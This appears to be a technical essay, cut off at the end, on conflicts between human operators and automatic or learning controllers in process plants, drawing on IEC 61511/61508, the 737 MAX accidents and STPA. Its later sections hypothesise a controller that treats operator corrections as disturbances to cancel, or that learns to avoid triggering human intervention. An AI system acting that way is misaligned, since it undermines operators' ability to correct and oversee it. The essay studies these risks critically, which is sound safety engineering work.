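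The 2003 text treats some alarms as part of the safety instrumented system (SIS). If the SIS detects a dangerous fault in itself and the plant relies on an operator to make the process safe, for example by closing a valve, the alarm that alerts the operator must be independent of the basic process control system (BPCS). If the operator only has to call a technician, the alarm may be part of the BPCS.

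The operator in the drain-valve case fits none of these roles well. No alarm has sounded, no shutdown function is involved, and whether the action is a mistake depends on who is right about the level. A diagram in the 2003 text shows protection layers as nested rings. Ordinary operator supervision shares a ring with the BPCS, and process alarms "with operator corrective action" are in the next ring, so the operator and the controller have the same standing until an alarm sounds.

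### Screens, shutdown buttons and bypasses

Several clauses give either the operator or the SIS final authority in particular situations. The rules on the operator interface come closest to everyday control room work, but they are narrow, because both editions define that interface as the means of communication between a person and the SIS. The 2003 text requires it to show any status information critical to the SIS, such as whether a protective function has acted or been bypassed.

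Operators often see this information on the BPCS's own screens. When they do, the 2003 edition requires engineers to allow for credible failures of those screens, and the same rule appears among the 2016 clauses quoted by Kenexis, a consultancy. Another of those clauses requires a design in which wrong data from the BPCS cannot compromise safety, which was only a note in 2003. A display could satisfy all of these rules without showing the operator that the controller was closing the outlet in response to the drain.

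The 2003 text also calls for a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, unless the safety requirements specification states otherwise. The manual shutdown has to operate the SIS's valves without going through the logic solver, the unit that triggers automatic trips. An operator who distrusts the controller can therefore usually stop the process, but will be reluctant to do so just to lower the level by ten centimetres.

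After a trip, the SIS must hold the process in the safe state until a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. The controller cannot reopen the inlet just because it needs more liquid to meet its target. Each plant's specification determines who may carry out the reset. The 2003 text requires the plant to monitor the causes of demands, but the plant can do this after restarting, so the operator and the controller may be back in the same conflict within minutes.

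People overrule the SIS itself by bypassing it, usually so that a technician can test or repair something. Since 2003, plants have had to protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords. According to *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016), the second edition added requirements that plants set a maximum time for the bypass and provide compensating measures that keep the process safe in the meantime.

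Kenexis describes several bypass designs, which would differ in how well they protect against a learning controller. In one common design, the operator sets a switch on a BPCS screen, and the SIS accepts the command only if somebody has also turned a hard-wired key switch, but people may leave the key switch on. In another design, the SIS asks the BPCS to confirm each request before acting on it. This catches messages corrupted by a fault, but it would not catch a valid request from a controller that had learned to avoid trips by bypassing them, if somebody had given the controller access to the bypass switch.

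The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines a bypass as something that stops all or part of the safety instrumented system (SIS) from working. The level controller is not part of the SIS, so switching it to manual is not a bypass, and the rules on locks, time limits and compensating measures do not apply. A plant may let any operator switch the controller to manual for a week, or forbid it entirely.

At the trip point, the clauses rank the SIS above both the operator and the BPCS, and only an authorised bypass can stop it from acting. Below the trip point, IEC 61511, like IEC 61508, leaves open whether the operator or the BPCS ranks higher. Each plant's designers decide this, knowingly or not, when they choose what the manual switch does and who can use it.

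### Independence, and how much credit the BPCS can earn

Most of the rules on independence protect the SIS from the BPCS. Under the 2003 text, a BPCS that does not meet the standard must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. If the failure of a device, such as a valve, would upset normal control and so create a demand on the SIF that depends on it, the two systems may share that device only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. During validation, engineers confirm that "adverse interaction" with the BPCS does not affect the SIS. That phrase describes the drain-valve conflict quite well, but the check covers only interactions that affect the SIS.

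The 2003 text also prohibits artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration in an SIS logic solver that a plant selects for a SIL 2 function based on its past use. IEC 61508's software table only advises against similar techniques.

Since the BPCS does not have to meet IEC 61511, the standard limits how far a plant can rely on it. Under one limit, analysts who treat the BPCS as a source of trouble may not assume that it fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (about 0.088 times a year, or once in 11 years). The *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. Kenexis points out that a team that wants to use a lower rate has to treat the control loop as a SIL 1 safety controller.

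The other limit applies to the BPCS as a protection layer. In 2003 IEC required the layer's risk reduction factor to be below 10, and in 2016 it changed this to 10 or less, which Derbyshire describes as catching up with common practice. The second edition also lets an analyst count at most one BPCS layer in a sequence of events that the BPCS started, and at most two in any other sequence. According to IEC's 2020 report on the changes, the second edition had to respond to a trend towards sharing automation systems across several safety functions.

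These limits are useful with a learning controller because they stop a company from claiming that good control makes alarms and trips unnecessary. But the method can't account for a protection layer that counteracts another. It multiplies the risk by each layer's probability of failure, so even a layer that always fails, with a probability of 1, leaves the risk unchanged.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

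Layer-of-protection analysis is commonly used to work out how reliable a SIF needs to be. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each independent layer fails. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from a real separator.

Suppose that level control fails once in ten years because its transmitter drifts and reads too low, so that the controller lets the vessel fill. A separate transmitter sets off the high-level alarm, and the operator's response fails one time in ten. The SIF, which closes the inlet, fails on one demand in a hundred. The frequency of an overflow is

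0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the alarm runs in the BPCS, this already uses everything that the 2016 limits allow. The BPCS started the sequence, so it can supply only one layer, and that layer gets the maximum credit of 10.

Suppose the written response to the alarm is to open the drain. This lowers the controller's reading, which is already too low, so the controller closes the main outlet until the total outflow is back where it was. The level keeps rising even though the operator has done everything correctly. The alarm layer now fails every time, and the frequency becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, ten times higher.

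If the controller cancels a share *c* of the responses that would otherwise have worked, the layer fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9*c*. Cancelling even one in ten of these responses raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.19, which nearly doubles the frequency of overflows.

A learning controller could also create demands of its own. Suppose it has learned to keep the vessel fuller, because liquid that stays longer releases more of its gas, and it resists the drain to hold this higher level. This leaves less room for a surge of liquid, and the level reaches the trip point another 0.4 times a year with all the equipment working. Rajeshkumar M. quotes a definition of an initiating event as a "failure or deviation", so an analyst can count these events even though nothing has failed. The total is then 0.5 a year, and the frequency of overflows is 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

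| Illustrative case | Initiating events per year | Alarm response fails | SIF fails | Overflows per year | SIF failure probability needed for 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers work independently | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Controller cancels the response | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| It also causes more demands | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

The last column gives the failure probability that the SIF would need to bring the frequency back to once in 10,000 years on its own. In the worst case this is 0.0002, which is well inside SIL 3, a higher level than process plants usually use. The table stops at half a demand a year because the simple multiplication no longer holds when demands are frequent.

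There are probably cheaper remedies than a better SIF. A drain that can carry more than the whole inflow will lower the level whatever the controller does, even with the outlet fully closed. Closing the inlet by hand also works, since the controller cannot fill an isolated vessel. An alarm procedure that tells the operator to close the inlet could therefore keep its credit, while one that relies on a small drain could not. The team can find this out only by asking how the controller will react to each step of the procedure.

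### Whether the existing rules already catch the conflict

A defender of IEC 61511 could reply that the second and third cases result from poor analysis rather than a gap in the standard. The 2003 text requires the hazard analysis to record any credit for human intervention and the assumptions behind it. The design team must then assess whether failures of the protection layers depend on each other or on the BPCS. A team that did this properly would notice that the controller can cancel the drain, and would give the alarm response no credit.

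The definitions support this reply. Under IEC (2016), two events are dependent if the probability of both happening together is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. In the first case, the control failure and the failed response coincide about 0.01 times a year. When the controller cancels the response, they coincide 0.1 times a year. If the team defines the layer's task as lowering the level, and not just opening a valve, this second case is a dependent failure even though the operator, the alarm and the drain valve all worked.

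A team that looked only for common cause failures could miss a case in which the controller cancels the drain. In 2016, IEC redefined common cause failures as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and are not consequences of each other. Process safety practitioners can follow the new wording more easily, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017). The cancelled drain does not fit the definition because no second device has failed and the lost response is a direct consequence of what the controller did.

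The defender could add that the standard provides for later checks on the first analysis. The 2003 text requires plants to compare the actual demand rate on each SIF with the rate they assumed, and a note recommends reviewing how changes to the BPCS affect demands. Since 2016 the standard has also required plants to review the hazard analysis itself to confirm that its assumptions still hold.

The reply seems right for a PID controller or a learning controller that has been frozen. Engineers can test its response to an open drain once in a simulator and rely on the result until something else in the plant changes. If they fail to ask the question, they are more at fault than IEC.

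For a controller that learns online, the reply is much weaker, because the test result may stop being true without anyone making a decision. The note on BPCS changes is only a recommendation, and it helps only if someone notices that something has changed. The mandatory review could catch the new behaviour, but Derbyshire observes that how often plants should carry it out is still an open question.

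At the rates in the table, counting demands can take years to reveal a change. In the first case, a demand on the SIF should occur once in a hundred years. If the controller begins to cancel the operator's responses, that becomes once in ten years, and there is still a 61% chance that five years will pass without a trip (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61). Even at half a demand a year, there is a 37% chance of two years without one. Logging every occasion on which the operator and the controller moved valves to opposite effect would reveal the problem much sooner, but the rules on monitoring demands do not require such a log.

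The reply also does not cover what happens before the alarm. The analysis gives the operator no credit for ordinary supervision, so its result does not change when the controller cancels the operator's actions during that period. A team could follow every rule on dependent failures and still have no reason to look at the drain valve until the level had reached 0.7 metres.

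## Accidents of 1994–2019 in which operators and automation worked against each other

Conflicts between people and automatic control contributed to an explosion at a Welsh oil refinery in 1994 and to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. Official investigators have described both cases in detail. Neither involved machine learning. The refinery accident happened four years before the first edition of IEC 61508, and aviation has its own safety rules, but the standard's definitions of failure are general enough to apply to both cases.

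### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, about five hours before an explosion at the refinery complex in Milford Haven, an electrical storm upset several of its units. A lightning strike started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. By the end of the morning, the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit fed by the distillation unit that was still running.

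*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains how the accident happened. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had malfunctioned and was shut. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. Liquid passed through a drum on the flare line, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source 110 metres away. The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn out, which they did by Tuesday evening.

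The control system showed the outlet valve as open throughout. Operators could in principle have detected the error, because a vessel with an open outlet should not keep filling. But they would have had to compare flows and levels across the unit, and HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview. The large number of alarms also made operators respond to them less effectively.

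An alarm flood acts like a common cause failure of the operators' responses. If an analyst has credited two alarm responses with a tenfold risk reduction each, but operators miss both alarms because hundreds of others are sounding, the second response reduces the risk almost no further.

The valve is the most likely random hardware failure, but even this is uncertain, because HSE blames inadequate maintenance of plant and instruments, and IEC 61508 classes failures caused by poor procedures as systematic. The poor displays and the excess of alarms are systematic too. HSE also found that somebody had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. This is another systematic failure, and IEC 61508's rules on modification address it directly.

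Little of the Milford Haven accident remains to be explained by the interaction between people and automation. The operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, and the control system's false valve indication misled them into thinking they could. The system did not act against them. Milford Haven is therefore good evidence about observation conflicts, but weak evidence about cases where operators and controllers give opposite commands.

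### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) so that the aircraft would feel enough like its predecessors for pilots to need no simulator training. MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts only when a pilot is flying by hand, the wing flaps are up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high. The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

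On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. In just over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, for one to seven seconds each time. After each push the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their electric trim switches, and the aircraft stayed at roughly 5,000 feet.

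The pilots' normal correction was to use electric trim, but each use reset MCAS, which could then act again five seconds later. If the pilots trimmed back less than MCAS had moved the stabiliser, the difference accumulated.

The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The next nose-down command lasted eight seconds and moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 on its scale, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further commands, the pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that American certification rules allow, but still did not hold the aircraft's altitude. All 189 people on board died.

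A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor the evening before. After 12 MCAS activations, or 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they threw the switches that cut off electric trim, and they landed safely. Their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the switches or the continuous stall warning. Cutting off the automation resolved the conflict, but neither crew had been told about MCAS, and the second crew did not find the solution in time.

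On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a wrong angle-of-attack reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the probable cause to also include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of thrust, AINonline (2022) reported.

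The two agencies agreed that MCAS had wrongly pushed the nose down but disagreed about whether the pilots' response was also a cause. After an overflow at the separator, one side could similarly blame the controller for closing the outlet, while the other could blame the operator for relying on the drain.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS command "major", the second lowest of four grades of severity. At that grade, Boeing did not have to work through how each component might fail or which failures could combine. The rating depended on the assumption, consistent with official American guidance, that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

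In the simulator tests behind the rating, the stabiliser moved by 0.6 degrees, the original limit on one MCAS command. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but did not test that case in the simulator. At the new limit, two uncorrected commands were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down stop. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed that pilots would trim out each command.

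The rating also determined whether one sensor was enough. KNKT gives the permitted failure probability as one in 100,000 for a major condition and one in ten million for a hazardous one, the next grade up. From the few events in the MAX fleet's short service, it estimates roughly that a sensor failed about once in a million hours. That rate meets the limit for a major condition but is ten times the limit for a hazardous one. Across all 737s, KNKT counts 25 stall warnings at or soon after take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one in ten million. On that record, a single sensor nearly meets the stricter limit. Boeing's larger error was in predicting how the pilots and the software would interact after the sensor had failed.

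Human factors specialists use the term *mode confusion* when a person thinks the automation is in one mode but it is in another, as when an operator opens the drain believing that somebody has already switched the level controller to manual. An *automation surprise* is any automatic action that the person did not expect and cannot readily explain. The Lion Air pilots switched MCAS on and off by moving the flaps, since it worked only with the flaps up. But they had never heard of MCAS, so they could hardly have been confused about its mode, and "surprise" is the more accurate term. KNKT also thinks that pilots might have mistaken MCAS for the familiar Speed Trim System, which moves the stabiliser too, but more slowly.

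A clear display of the current mode reduces operators' confusion more than their surprise, because a controller can be in the displayed mode and still do something they have not seen before.

### Sorting the Lion Air accident

The table applies IEC 61508's definitions to the main events that KNKT describes.

| What went wrong | Category |
|---|---|
| The original sensor became unreliable in the cold, and an engineer replaced it | Probably a random hardware failure |
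| A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, using test equipment for which it had no written procedure | Systematic failure |
| An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work as Boeing intended | Systematic failure |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | Systematic failure, if the design counts as an error |
| Manuals and training left out MCAS | Systematic failure |
| Trimming re-armed MCAS, and MCAS undid the trimming | Disputed |

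The only likely random failure was in a sensor that was replaced before the crash. The replacement gave wrong readings because somebody had miscalibrated it, and any sensor calibrated the same way would also have given wrong readings.

IEC 61508's methods would probably have prevented this crash if Boeing had used them and had rated the hazard high enough. Comparing two sensors' readings would have revealed a 21-degree difference before MCAS acted. But under IEC 61508, as in aviation, the rigour of the methods depends on an earlier judgement about risk. An analyst who assumes that people will reliably correct the automation will ask for less protection, and every later stage will be based on that assumption.

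Adding a sensor would also have removed only the trigger. MCAS was designed to re-arm after the pilots trimmed, and the software did so correctly. KNKT wrote that "the MCAS software continues to work against them" even when the pilots respond every time.

### Accidents without a failed component

Some researchers think that safety engineers pay too much attention to failures. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats safety as a matter of control and develops a method of hazard analysis from that idea. Her colleague Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial*, calls accidents "a control problem, not a failure problem". He still counts component failures among the causes, along with unsafe interactions among components and flawed requirements.

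The theory describes every controller, human or automatic, as receiving feedback, keeping a model of the process it controls, and using that model to choose its next action. Accidents often happen when the model is wrong, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. At Milford Haven, the control system's model showed a valve as open when it was shut. On Lion Air 610, the model in MCAS showed the nose as too high, while the pilots' model did not include MCAS. Two controllers can also each have an accurate model of the process but no model of the other, as with the operator and the level controller at the separator.

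Supporters of the theory cite accidents in which, they argue, no component failed. Slides from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, give the example of a European Mars lander that hit the ground at 300 kilometres an hour but could withstand only 10. According to the slides, all its components operated as designed. The slides make a similar point about Hitomi, a Japanese satellite lost in 2016, whose emergency "safe hold" mode had incorrect settings.

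These examples are less damaging to IEC 61508 than they look, because the standard also covers errors in design and specification, and incorrect settings are a textbook systematic failure. "No component failed" here means that no component broke or departed from its design, so much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "failure". The more substantial claim is that engineers who look for failures will overlook hazards that arise when everything works.

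A common practice is to divide a system into functions and ask how each could fail. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that this does not help to identify a function that is missing from the list or one that is unsafe as designed. For the separator, the list would include "hold the level" and "drain liquid on command" but probably not "coordinate the drain with the outlet", so nobody would ask how that function could fail.

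### STPA, step by step

Leveson built systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on this theory. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents its four steps in a diagram from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then work out scenarios that could cause those actions. The separator is a small example, again with an illustrative target level of 0.5 metres, an alarm at 0.7 and a trip at 0.9.

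The losses are an explosion and lost production, and the hazards that could lead to them are a level that is too high or too low.

The control loops come next. The controller operates the main outlet valve, the operator the drain valve, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) the inlet valve. A drawing of these loops would have three arrows into the vessel but none between the drain valve and the controller, which detects draining only as a fall in the level. The drawing would also show whether the operator's screen displays the outlet valve's position.

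For the third step, the MIT lecture notes list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to one action by each party.

| Way of being unsafe | Controller closes the outlet | Operator opens the drain |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | Level is falling towards the gas limit | Level is rising and the outlet cannot cope |
| Given when unsafe | Operator is draining to bring down a high level | Level is already low |
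| Too early or too late | Closes after gas has reached the outlet | Opens too late to prevent a trip |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Stays partly closed after the operator shuts the drain | Stays open after the level has recovered |

The second entry for the controller is the drain-valve conflict, which the analyst finds without assuming any failure. The last entry is less obvious. If 5 litres a second flow in and the operator drains 2, the controller cuts the outlet flow to 3. If the operator then shuts the drain and the controller does not reopen the outlet, the vessel gains 2 litres a second. With a cross-section of one square metre, its level would rise from 0.5 metres to the trip level in 200 seconds.

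In the last step, analysts look for possible causes of each unsafe action. A diagram in IPA's slides lists prompts, including conflicting control actions, missing communication with another controller, and incorrect modification or adaptation. Missing communication applies to the separator. A position switch on the drain valve could supply the missing signal, and engineers could then write a rule that stops the controller from closing the outlet further while the drain is open, unless the level falls below, say, 0.3 metres. Without that exception, an operator who forgot to close the drain could let gas escape.

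STPA does not produce a failure probability, so a plant would still need another method to choose the safety integrity level (SIL) for the trip. It also depends on people who know how the plant works, and asking four questions about every action of every controller takes a lot of work on a large site. Its advocates report good results. According to IPA's slides, a comparison at MIT found that STPA captured everything in an existing high-quality fault tree for TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. That is encouraging, but the comparison was done at the university where Leveson and Thomas work.

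Other engineers have tried STPA on plants more like the separator. Kim and Lundteigen (2018), in *Application of STPA to Subsea Systems*, describe studies of seabed gas compression and subsea well isolation. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a study of steam isolation in a nuclear power plant, where both operators and automation can give the command.

### Whether IEC 61508 already covers this

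Engineers who work with IEC 61508 can answer that the standard already covers what Leveson describes. If the controller and the operator should coordinate and nobody wrote that down, the omission is a specification error and the conflict is a systematic failure. The team could not argue that people are outside its remit, because IEC 61508 requires a hazard analysis to consider reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including misuse. It is highly foreseeable that an operator will open a drain valve because the level looks high.

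Before the 737 MAX accidents, Boeing's staff considered repeated activation of MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim system, but misjudged its effects. It is not clear that an STPA table posing the same question would have led them to a better answer. They needed a simulator test with ordinary pilots, a false sensor reading and the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, and conventional hazard analysis would have allowed them to run one.

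However, if every harmful interaction proves that a requirement was missing, then "systematic failure" covers everything except worn hardware, and engineers can apply the label only after they have recognised the problem. A specification does not show whether an absent requirement was unnecessary or forgotten. STPA at least includes a procedure for finding such omissions by comparing the actions of controllers that affect the same quantity. The two approaches are compatible, since a team could use STPA for the hazard analysis that IEC 61508 requires.

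The answer is also weaker for ordinary control. IEC 61508 does not require a safety requirements specification there, so there is no required document that could have omitted the drain valve. In this respect MCAS was more like the level controller than a trip, because its purpose was to adjust how the aircraft handled in normal flight.

Like the similar defence of IEC 61511, the answer largely succeeds for a controller with fixed behaviour. A controller that changes after the study is a harder case, as MCAS shows. When Boeing deliberately raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, the company reviewed the hazard assessment but did not update all of the safety documents, and KNKT concluded that the regulator's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. Online learning would produce such changes without anyone deciding on them.

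STPA has the same difficulty. It prompts analysts to think about adaptation, and Leveson's book has a section on how controls degrade over time, but somebody still has to repeat the analysis when the controller changes.

A rule that limits behaviour stays valid longer than a prediction of it. If fixed logic enforces the rule about the outlet, as a safety bag would, the rule holds whatever the controller learns, and to that extent the answer from IEC 61508 still works. But the rule covers only the conflict the team anticipated. Suppose the controller also commands the valve on the gas line. It could learn to open that valve when the level falls, which lowers the pressure in the vessel and slows the flow through the drain. The outlet would still comply with the rule, but the operator would again find that opening the drain had less effect than it should.

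## Learning controllers in plants since 2022, and conflict when nothing has failed

The separator example is invented, but chemical plants have run real learning controllers since 2022. Most appear to be frozen. Even so, operators at the best-documented plant asked whether they could switch theirs off while it was working correctly.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

On 17 January 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller began controlling two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards actions with higher rewards. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.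 It belonged to a business of the chemical company JSR that is now ENEOS Materials. The controller had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam.

Until the AI took over, operators who knew both valves well had set them by hand, because the plant's automatic control could not handle changes in the weather. ENEOS chose the column for that reason. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that an ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the company did not want to replace PID control where it already worked well.

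The trial had to run for at least 30 days entirely under AI control to count as a success (Chemical Processing, *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*). It ran for 35 days, until the annual maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, which does not show how it would compare with a good conventional controller. PTQ, a refining trade magazine, reported in its *Q2 2025 Issue* (2025) that the column had been under AI control for more than two years.

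Engineers handed over control in stages. They trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design data, compared its outputs with past records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. During these checks, operators typed its suggested valve settings into the control system. The controller moved the valves directly only after the checks were finished. The plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment still provided protection, and staff could stop the AI and go back to the ordinary control system.

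In Yokogawa's later case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked if it was OK to stop the AI. The AI was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Nothing had failed, but the operators' assessment of what the column needed differed from the controller's, which Wen would class as an interpretation conflict. It did not become an action conflict, because the operators asked first and the AI stayed on. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but the operators on shift evidently needed more explanation than they had.

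The controller probably does not learn in service and changes only when a new version is released. Yokogawa calls it "self-learning", but in its account the learning took place on the simulator. An improved version went into service in April 2022, and staff say they can return to the current version if the next one is disappointing. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that the algorithm runs without being retrained for every operational change. Staff also report that the operators are now comfortable with the controller, as one would expect if its behaviour stayed the same long enough to become familiar.

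### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 Yokogawa had several coordinated AI agents running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a solvent, amine, strips carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions, according to *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025). The agents trained on a simulator, and engineers connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The announcement does not specify whether the agents go on learning, or how an operator can take back one part of the process while the other agents keep running.

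In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform whose agents make recommendations and also take some decisions on the operator's behalf when the process behaves abnormally. Honeywell demonstrated it, still as a proof of concept, on a live petrochemical plant at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes mostly potential benefits. A safety analysis may give credit for an operator's response to an alarm in these same abnormal situations. A plant that lets agents act in them would have to check whether the operator can still make that response.

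Refineries use similar controllers. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) describes one that completes hundreds of thousands of simulated runs before it acts on the plant, within limits that its users set. At the refiner Big West, operators noticed that the AI on one distillation column made several small adjustments at once, whereas they were used to making one large change and waiting for a sample. PTQ reports that this practice then spread to control desks without AI.

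Other companies leave the decision to the operator. In November 2026 Evonik described a system at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommends operating conditions on a dashboard. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. An operator who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it, so no action conflict can arise.

### Whether any plant controller learns in service

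The clearest documented case of learning in service comes from a microalgae reactor, a shallow 80-square-metre pond in Almería, Spain. Gil, Del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning meets bioprocess control through behaviour cloning*, controlled its acidity for eight days. Every ten seconds, the controller set the flow of carbon dioxide to between 0 and 10 litres a minute. It had first learned from four days of a conventional controller's records. At 23:59 each night, a program updated its parameters with the day's data. Each update made only 50 passes through the data, compared with 4,000 in the initial training, because too much updating could have made the controller unstable.

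This arrangement lies between periodic retraining and continuous online learning. The controller worked only in sufficient sunlight, so its behaviour was fixed during each working day, but anyone who had got used to it had a slightly different controller the next day. The procedure that Gil and colleagues set out has no step in which a person tests or approves the new version.

In a three-day simulation, the researchers also compared a conventional controller, a frozen learning controller and one that learned nightly. Nightly learning accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain in accuracy over the conventional controller, but very little of the gain in smoothness. The accumulated error was 2,339 with the conventional controller, 2,277 with the frozen one and 2,162 with nightly learning. The total movement of the control signal was 302, 150 and 140, respectively. A plant where the main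 aim is to move the valves less could get nearly all of that benefit without any learning in service.

There is much less evidence from larger plants. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a "persistent gap" between simulation studies and industrial use. It mentions a controller for an industrial distillation column that learned from historical records and was then fine-tuned online "for real-world deployment", but this description does not show whether the controller ever ran the column, or for how long. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the same two stages and uses a stirred chemical reactor as its case study. A trade article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes refinery optimisation software that "continuously learns", which may mean only that the software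 makes new forecasts from fresh data without changing its parameters.

Plants have good reasons to want online learning, so it may well spread. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, report that a simulator-trained controller ran stably on the heating network of a research factory but performed much worse than in simulation. They add that industrial energy systems keep changing, as equipment loses efficiency or companies add components, and that each change may require engineers to revise the simulator and retrain the controller. A controller that learned from the plant would avoid much of that work.

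### How learning can cause a conflict

Online learning could make a controller work against its operators in at least three ways, none of which needs a fault.

The controller may behave differently from what operators learned in training. Operators also learn how a controller behaves by watching it, and adjust their habits to suit, as they did at Big West. If its parameters then change, their knowledge is out of date, and the display may not show the change. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a controller that performs well can lose operators' acceptance if it runs the plant very differently from the familiar rules. The operators at Yokkaichi had to get used to a new controller once, but with nightly updates they might have to do so repeatedly.

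The controller may also learn from operators' overrides. This has not been documented in any of the deployments above, so the argument here rests on reasoning rather than observation. What the controller learns depends largely on the reward. If training rewards imitation, the controller may copy an action without the reason for it. Suppose an operator lowers the separator's level every Tuesday because a pipeline cleaning run will push extra liquid into the vessel. The controller has no access to the cleaning schedule, so it could learn to lower the level on Tuesdays even after the schedule changes. Imitation is a realistic design. Gil and colleagues cite a pressure controller for crude oil distillation that learned from operators' decisions and improved through online retraining.

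Developers might instead penalise the controller for manual interventions, since vendors present fewer interventions as a benefit. The controller would then learn to avoid whatever makes people step in. This is useful if it removes the cause of their concern, but harmful if it only keeps the level inside the range where nobody reacts.

Lastly, the controller may treat an operator's correction as a disturbance to cancel. In control engineering, a disturbance is any outside influence that moves the measured quantity away from its target, such as an operator opening a drain valve. At Almería, staff diluted the pond at irregular times after harvesting. Gil and colleagues classed the dilution as a disturbance, supplied its flow rate to the controller, and designed the nightly learning to make the controller better at rejecting such effects. That was the right aim because the staff were not trying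 to change the acidity, whereas the separator's operator opens the drain to change the level.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* warns that once automation classifies a corrective action as human error, it will carry out its fixed program regardless of the circumstances, and cites MCAS as an example. A learning controller could start without such a rule and learn one from data.

### The separator before and after an update

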